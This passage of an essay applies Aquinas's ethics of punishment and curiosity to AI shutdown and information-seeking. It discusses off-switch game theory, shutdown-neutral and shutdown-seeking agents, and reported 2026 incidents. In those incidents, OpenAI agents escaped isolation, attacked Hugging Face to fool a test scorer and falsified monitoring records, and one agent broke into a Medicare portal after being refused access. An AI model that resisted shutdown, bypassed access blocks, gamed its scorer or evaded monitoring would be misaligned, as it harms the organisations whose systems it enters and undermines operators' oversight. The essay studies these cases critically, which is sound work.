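If the robot waits, a user who knows her own interests will allow the good plan and stop the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

The result assumes, as *The Off-Switch Game* puts it, that the human is "not too irrational". If the user makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever kind of plan it is, waiting is worth

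6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is greater than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If *e* is higher, the robot would do better to disable the switch and act. A robot certain that its plan was worth 10 would gain nothing by waiting even for a perfect user, and would lose by waiting for a user who ever made mistakes.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programming errors can have the same effect. The robot defers because it expects a shutdown order to give it information about what is valuable. If the designers specify its possible goals wrongly, it may become confident in a false account of what people want. The order will then give it no new information, and it may not defer when people most need to shut it down.

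Aquinas's prisoner, by contrast, owes obedience because the judge has authority over him. A guilty man may know far more about his crime than the judge does and learn nothing from the sentence, but he still has to obey it. Authority therefore has an advantage over evidence as a basis for shutdown, because a machine would still have to defer when it was certain of the facts. The disadvantage is that the machine has to know who has authority, which a robot in the off-switch game does not need to know.

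### Removing the preference

Thornley's theorem applies to an agent that prefers being shut down to staying on, or the reverse. Designers could avoid the theorem by building an agent with neither preference. Ordinary indifference would be fragile, because a small improvement to one option would make the agent prefer it. If the agent instead had a gap in its preferences, like the one between the jobs in Lisbon and Oslo, it would still have no preference after the improvement.

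Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents this way. An agent may prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could step on a button that delayed their shutdown. Cullen and colleagues rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for varying how long they ran. If the agent can run for two or five steps, its "neutrality" is

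−(*p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₅ log₂ *p*₅)

where *p*₂ and *p*₅ are the chances that it runs for two or five steps. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always picks the same length and reaches its maximum of 1 when it picks each length half the time. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and use of their time.

Thorstad objects that such designs impose a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps but 100 coins in five. An ordinary agent always delays shutdown and gets 100. A neutral agent delays it half the time and averages 50.5. This loss grows without limit as more coins become available in the longer run. Yet both agents get the maximum score for use of their time, because Cullen and colleagues' measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge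 that this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

The objection is sound if people want the agent to decide how long to work. It matters less if the operators set the running time themselves and can extend it when they see uncollected coins, although that takes their attention. The example also shows a problem that Thorstad doesn't stress. The neutral agent still postpones its shutdown in half of its runs, because it loses nothing by doing so. Its lack of preference should keep it from giving anything up to stay on, but doesn't make it obedient.

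Some researchers combine this approach with uncertainty about what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person, who sends it her preferences along with a shutdown instruction.

### One developer's rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a long statement in ordinary language of how Claude should behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object openly and may refuse to take part in work it considers wrong, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their efforts or copy itself out of their reach. If an instruction to stop really comes from Anthropic, Claude should comply, and say so if it disagrees.

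Under the constitution, Claude should also withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, but even then it should not resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic's reason is that its training methods are imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, forbids the company's models from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals in their own right.

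The official who carries out a sentence fits these rules more closely than the prisoner does. In II-II 64.6, Aquinas says that the official should not obey if the sentence contains an intolerable error, since otherwise the executioners of the martyrs would have an excuse. If the injustice isn't obvious, he should carry out the order, because he has no power to re-examine his superior's judgement. His right to refuse to do wrong doesn't include a right to stay in his post after his superior dismisses him.

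### Four shutdowns at a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to guard its pharmacy and adjust the pumps that give patients their drugs.

In the simplest case, the hospital's director orders the system off so that technicians can replace it. Like a prisoner under a just sentence, a corrigible system may not fight. But the prisoner may escape before the sentence is carried out, while the system should stay where it is and even repair a broken off switch. Aquinas's rule on appeals, however, carries over well. The system could object if it thought the replacement was dangerous, but it shouldn't object merely to gain a few more hours.

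In the second case, burglars use a stolen password to order the system to shut down so that they can rob the pharmacy. Aquinas would let a person resist robbers with moderate force. Thornley's first condition still applies, because it doesn't depend on who presses the shutdown button. MIRI's definition doesn't require the system to cooperate, because the burglars aren't its creators. Anthropic's rules would still require the system not to resist.

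Aquinas says in II-II 64.1 that a man who kills someone else's ox sins because of the loss to its owner, not because he kills an ox. The burglars likewise wrong the hospital and not the system, so the hospital can decide how to protect itself. It could require a second password, or install a separate alarm that rings whenever the system shuts down. Either would hinder the burglars without training the system to fight a shutdown, a skill it might later use against the director. A system that checks a password to find out whether an order is genuine isn't resisting its operators.

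In the third case, the director asks the system to run the shutdown command itself. The prisoner's exemption from helping with his own execution and Vitoria's worry about the poison both come from the ban on suicide. The system has no life to take, so it should run the command. Thornley's ban on causing the button to be pressed is still useful because it covers systems that switch themselves off when nobody has asked.

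Thorstad drops that ban, since he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. Goldstein and Robinson go further in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) and propose giving an AI system the final goal of being shut down. If it learned to escape human control, it would use its new abilities to press its own off switch rather than harm anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a system might manipulate people into switching it off, for example by threatening them, but Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is manageable. Their proposal is the opposite of Aquinas's view that human beings can never aim at their own death. Aquinas also says of martyrs that nobody ought to give another person occasion to act unjustly, which would be a good rule for a system whose goal led it to provoke its own shutdown.

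The fourth case is the hardest. The director orders an immediate shutdown without knowing that a patient in intensive care depends on one of the pumps. Vitoria contrasts a bystander who could have prevented a shipwreck but had no duty to with a sailor who deserts his ship in a storm. Even if the sailor doesn't want the ship to sink, he counts as willing it because preventing it was his job. A nurse in charge of the pump would be in the sailor's position, so she shouldn't leave as soon as her shift is cancelled.

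Thornley's first condition requires the system to stop at once. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the earlier game to cases where the human and the machine know different things, and shows that private information can give the machine a reason to avoid shutdown. Telling the human more doesn't reliably fix this, because extra information on either side can make the machine defer more or less. *Human Control* (2023) proposes "shutdown instructability", a formal version of corrigibility that implies appropriate shutdown and no harm to the user, though a patient on the ward may not be the user.

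It is probably best to settle the matter before the emergency. The hospital can define shutdown to include a short handover, in which the system reports which patients depend on it and each pump holds a safe rate until a nurse takes over. The director would also need a second switch that skips the handover, in case the system itself is poisoning patients. A designer who accepts corrigibility has to accept that the director might press this switch by mistake, and that someone could then die whom a disobedient system would have saved.

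### Unjust orders and things without a life

Of everything in Aquinas's account, designers have most reason to leave out his permission to resist an unjust sentence. Suppose operators issue 10,000 shutdown orders, of which 10 are unjust, and a system classifies 99% of each kind correctly. If it resists every order it judges unjust, it will resist about 10 unjust orders and about 100 proper ones. A prisoner can make mistakes too, but he at least knows whether he committed the crime. A system with badly trained values could be wrong about what justice is, so it might resist most confidently when its operators most needed to stop it.

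Accepting shutdown could help a wrongdoer, such as a corrupt minister who switches off an auditing system to hide a theft. But other people can still object, restart the system or take the minister to court, and the designers can require two officials to approve a shutdown. Aquinas tells the innocent prisoner not to resist if a grave disturbance would follow. A machine that fights its operators whenever it thinks them unjust could cause such a disturbance even when it is right, because people could no longer trust any machine of the same design to accept shutdown.

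The stakes also differ, because an innocent man who submits loses his life. This is why Aquinas lets him fight and why a judge needs a good reason to condemn him. On Aquinas's principles, an artefact has no such claim, since he holds that even plants and animals exist for human use. A director who switches off a hospital system therefore must justify the decision to the patients and staff who rely on it, but she does not owe the system a trial.

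Shutdown is also usually reversible, since a company can keep the weights and run them again. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of the models it releases for as long as the company exists. Its reasons include the value users place on particular models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. A Thomist who regards Claude as an artefact could accept the first reason and reject the second. If models did have interests, switching one off for good would need the kind of justification that Aquinas demands of a judge, so operators who are unsure have a strong reason to store the weights until they know.

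## Studiousness, curiosity and limits on information-seeking

Aquinas thinks the inclination to know the truth needs limits, as the inclination to stay alive does. He uses "studiousness" for a well-ordered desire to know and "curiosity" for a disordered one. How to limit information-seeking became a practical question for AI in June and July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers while looking for information.

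### A virtue that works in two directions

In New Advent's *Question 166. Studiousness* (II-II 166), Aquinas makes studiousness a part of temperance, the virtue that keeps natural desires from becoming excessive. The soul naturally desires to know, just as the body desires food and sex, so the desire to know needs moderation too.

Aquinas considers the objection that knowledge belongs to the intellect, not to moral virtue. He replies that having a true estimate of things is a good that belongs to the intellectual virtues, while studiousness concerns a separate good, which is that a person's desire directs her mind rightly to this thing or that. A tax inspector who secretly reads her ex-husband's return may form an accurate idea of his income, but she shouldn't have looked. A test that scores only an AI model's answers can't detect this kind of fault.

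Temperance usually restrains people, but studiousness must also encourage them, because they have contrary inclinations about knowledge. The soul inclines them to seek it, while the body inclines them to avoid the trouble of learning. Aquinas thinks restraint is more essential to studiousness, since the desire to know concerns knowledge directly and laziness is only an obstacle to it.

Training can produce something like laziness in a machine, even though it has no body to get tired. If developers reward quick answers, an assistant may say from memory that two drugs are safe together without checking its reference book. A developer whose only aim was to make the assistant search less would make this worse.

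### How the desire to know goes wrong

According to New Advent's *Question 167. Curiosity* (II-II 167), knowing the truth is good in itself. It can be bad only through some result, as when a person becomes proud of what he knows or uses it to sin. The desire for knowledge can go wrong in more ways, and article 1 lists these:

- Pride or a wrong purpose: someone studies in order to feel superior, or to learn how to do wrong, as a burglar studies locks.
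- Neglect of duty: a less useful study draws a person away from one he owes. Jerome complained about priests who put down the gospels to read stage plays.
- A forbidden source: Aquinas's example is people who ask demons about the future.
- No proper end: someone studies created things without referring what he learns to the knowledge of God.
- Going beyond one's ability: people who study what they can't understand easily fall into error.

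Article 2 deals with sensory knowledge, which can be a distraction. Augustine admitted that the sight of a dog chasing a hare might distract him from serious thought. Sensory knowledge can also serve a harmful purpose, as when people pry into their neighbours' affairs to speak ill of them.

Aquinas allows someone to look into what others do in order to learn from their example, or to correct a wrongdoer in line with charity and "the duty of one's position". He thinks it is wrong to do so out of contempt, or merely to disturb them.

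This test depends heavily on intention. A man who opens his neighbour's medical letters because he is worried about her has a good intention, but most people today would say he has violated her privacy. The reference to a person's position helps, because a nurse may read letters that a neighbour may not. In the encyclopedia entry *Studiousness, Virtue of*, Kane reports that moralists' most common examples of curiosity are the "unjust" invasion of privacy and the "illegitimate" investigation of secrets. Both adjectives assume that some other rule already determines who may know what.

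### Curiosity as a virtue

The Conservative Reformer's *The Vanity of Understanding* notes that modern readers find this account puzzling because they regard curiosity as a leading intellectual virtue. Hobbes was already close to the modern view in *Leviathan*, where he defines curiosity as the desire to know why and how, and says that it distinguishes people from other animals. More recently, the philosopher Lani Watson has defended curiosity as the virtue of being motivated to acquire worthwhile knowledge one lacks.

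The disagreement is partly about words. Watson's curious person wouldn't count a stranger's parcels, because doing so probably isn't worthwhile, and Aquinas would often call such a curious person studious. But knowledge can be worthwhile and still be off limits, as when reading a rival's excellent unpublished research would require stealing it.

The case for curiosity is stronger when nobody can foresee what a study is good for. The mathematician G. H. Hardy took pride in the uselessness of number theory, which later became a basis of encryption. Aquinas can welcome work like Hardy's because he thinks truth is good in itself, though he would also want the mathematician to direct it toward God. A designer who leaves God out needs another end for inquiry, most obviously the purpose for which people want the information. An agent held too strictly to that purpose would not make a discovery like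 Hardy's.

### Why an agent may keep searching

An agent doesn't have to enjoy knowledge to seek it without limit. Information helps with almost any goal, so according to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals will tend to seek it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never leaves an agent that maximises expected utility worse off in expectation, because the agent can still do whatever it would have done without the information.

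Suppose an agent scores 1 for a correct estimate of a country's spending on eye surgery and 0 for a wrong one. Public figures give it a 70% chance of being right, and a closed file would raise that to 90%. The file is worth 0.2 to the agent. If the designer adds a penalty for opening closed files, but the penalty applies only when somebody notices, and the agent puts the chance of that at 10%, the penalty has to be greater than

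0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2

to keep the agent out. That is twice the value of a correct answer. With no penalty at all, the agent has a reason to open the file even if it is already 99% sure.

This agent wants information only as a means. Aquinas allows for that in 166.1, where he observes that greedy people study because they need to be skilled in earthly things. His remark suggests that a remedy should address the motive for studying. If a merchant studies day and night out of greed, restraining his love of learning would do little to curb the greed. Similarly, if an agent searches too much because of what its training rewarded, the developers should first change the reward.

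Some researchers have rewarded the search itself. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, which may be very rare. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, a player has to climb ladders and avoid a rolling skull before scoring anything. Researchers therefore added a bonus for surprise:

total reward = reward from the game + *β* × prediction error

Here the prediction error measures how badly the agent predicted what it would see next, and *β* scales the bonus. The agent goes where its predictions fail, learns to predict what happens there, and moves on as the bonus shrinks.

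The method had a well-known flaw called the "noisy TV" problem. Random static never becomes predictable, so an agent watching it keeps collecting the bonus. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) by putting a television in a virtual maze and letting the agent change the channel, which drastically slowed its progress towards the goal. The German Thomist Josef Pieper similarly described human curiosity as a wish to enjoy seeing rather than to grasp reality.

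In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error. An agent can't improve at predicting static, so static would stop earning it rewards. Later in 2018, Burda and colleagues tried another remedy. A fixed random network turned each screen into a set of numbers, and the agent earned a bonus when it failed to predict them, as it tended to do on unfamiliar screens. Since the agent no longer had to predict what would come next, randomness mattered much less. The agent beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge*. But once it had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over the skull, because surviving such moments was rare and therefore novel. By 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which also used novelty bonuses, had passed a standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark.

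Novelty bonuses probably don't explain the break-ins of 2026, in which agents were after information they expected to use.

### The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported in July that they had intended to steal the test's answers.

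Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI and reached a different conclusion. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake. Agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but they thought the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how to fool it.

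The agents' behaviour supports this account. The attack grew out of joint projects to deceive the scorer, and agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. The evidence is limited, though, because Wijk and colleagues relied on AI systems, which they call often unreliable, to read most of their roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts.

The other case began with an ordinary research question about medical spending, which OpenAI gave to an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

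The agent retrieved public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more concerned about how the agent had behaved. He says in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) that it met blocks, found a way around them and "didn't accept no for an answer".

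### Aquinas's disorders as questions about a search

Each disorder in question 167 suggests something to ask about an agent's search:

| Disorder | Question | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride or a wrong purpose | What will the agent use the information for? | To pass a test dishonestly | To answer a question about medical spending |
| Neglect of duty | Does the search displace work the agent owes? | Yes; some agents even risked failing their own tasks to help the group | No; it stayed on its subject |
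| A forbidden source | May the agent use this source? | No | No |
| No proper end | Does the search still serve the purpose behind the task? | No; fooling the scorer would make the test worthless | Doubtful; whoever wanted the statistics presumably didn't want a break-in |
| Going beyond one's ability | Can the agent judge what it finds? | Not reliably; it misjudged the scorer | Nothing reported |
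| Prying | Whose affairs does the search expose? | A company's private systems | A government's internal files, but apparently no patient's |

The Medicare agent does well by the criteria of purpose and duty, but it wrongly used a source that had denied it access. It resembles a diligent researcher who breaks into a locked archive because the library's copy is missing a page. Training an agent to refuse harmful projects wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because the project was harmless.

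The Hugging Face agents also sought information for a wrong purpose. Pride describes their fault poorly, since wanting a pass mark isn't the same as taking pride in one. Learning something in order to do wrong fits much better. Neglect of duty is harder to apply, because an agent can't owe its operators the solution to an impossible problem, though it did owe them a report that the problem seemed impossible.

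Aquinas's question about ability was meant for people who take up subjects beyond their capacity, but these agents were skilled enough to break into a company. After reading a paper about the test, they had concluded that the scorer would check how they obtained each answer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so hundreds of agents put days of work into getting round an obstacle that didn't exist. For a machine, the question should cover the quality of its evidence as well as its ability.

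Prying mattered least in both cases, partly by luck, because the portal held only aggregated data. If it had also held medical histories, an agent willing to bypass a refusal to get a spending figure might have bypassed one that protected patients.

### Scope, permissions and data minimisation

Developers and regulators already limit what software may find out. They can restrict the scope of a task, so that an agent asked about medical spending doesn't look into defence. They can restrict the software's access. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that every program have only the privileges it needs for its job, and this is still the usual standard. They can also require data minimisation, as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does by limiting personal data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose of the processing.

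These limits rule out different faults. The Medicare agent kept to its topic, and it might have satisfied data minimisation, since aggregate statistics aren't normally personal data and the closed figures may have been necessary for a complete answer. Only the limit on access clearly ruled out what it did. By contrast, a hospital clerk who uses her own valid password to look up a neighbour has access to the file but no purpose that requires it.

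In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, advised people to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a human review and approve their actions. Looking up health spending would have seemed low-risk to almost anyone. The advice on human approval fits this case better, because a person asked to approve a way around the portal's blocks would probably have refused.

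Human approval is difficult with hundreds of agents working at once, and agents may get around limits on access. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had given the agents neither internet access nor a way to communicate, but that they obtained both. OpenAI has promised tighter limits on internet access, better isolation and more monitoring of agents' written reasoning. But agents can undermine monitoring by falsifying part of the record. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts, though they saw only small trials of it.

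OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident internally by 12 August but didn't email the agency responsible until 10 September. The Australian government now plans to make companies report such incidents and to set up a regulator that can impose penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. These measures should shorten such delays, but they apply only after an agent has exceeded its limits.

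### What studiousness adds

An agent that still wants what is behind an external limit will look for gaps in it. Studiousness would change what the agent wants, so that it treated a refusal as a reason to stop rather than an obstacle. Wijk and colleagues found that the Hugging Face agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected the group's research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. They already had the relevant knowledge, so a clearer rule might have changed little. In the terms of question 166, the fault lay in their desire rather than their estimate of things.

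Studiousness also rules out the crude solution of making agents give up early, because persistence is half of what Aquinas praises in it. OpenAI called one of the models in the attack a "highly-persistent internal model", but people want an agent to read a tenth report if the first nine haven't settled the question, provided it is allowed to read it.

A trainer has to balance the two halves, and Aquinas doesn't say how. Suppose a correct solution earns 1, and an honest report that the task can't be done earns *r*. If effort doesn't lower the score, an agent that maximizes its expected score will report failure when its chance of a solution is below *r*. If it has a 40% chance of fooling the scorer on an impossible task, it will cheat unless *r* is above 0.4. But if *r* is 0.45, the same agent will give up on any task that it has a 44% chance of solving honestly. No value of *r* gives the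 trainer both honesty and perseverance. She needs either a scorer that agents can rarely fool or an agent that doesn't count cheating as an option. The second is close to what Aquinas means by a virtue, but describing that virtue doesn't tell her how to train it.

Studiousness can't determine who is entitled to refuse, either. Suppose a corrupt minister's staff deny an auditor the ministry's accounts. She would fail in her duty if she accepted every refusal, and Aquinas would let her inquire further because of her position. She can ask a court to order the minister to hand over the accounts, but she may not break into his office. An AI agent has only the position people give it, so its operators have to decide in advance whom it should ask when it is refused. The Medicare agent could have told the person who set the task that the figures weren't public, and that person could have asked the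 Australian government for them.
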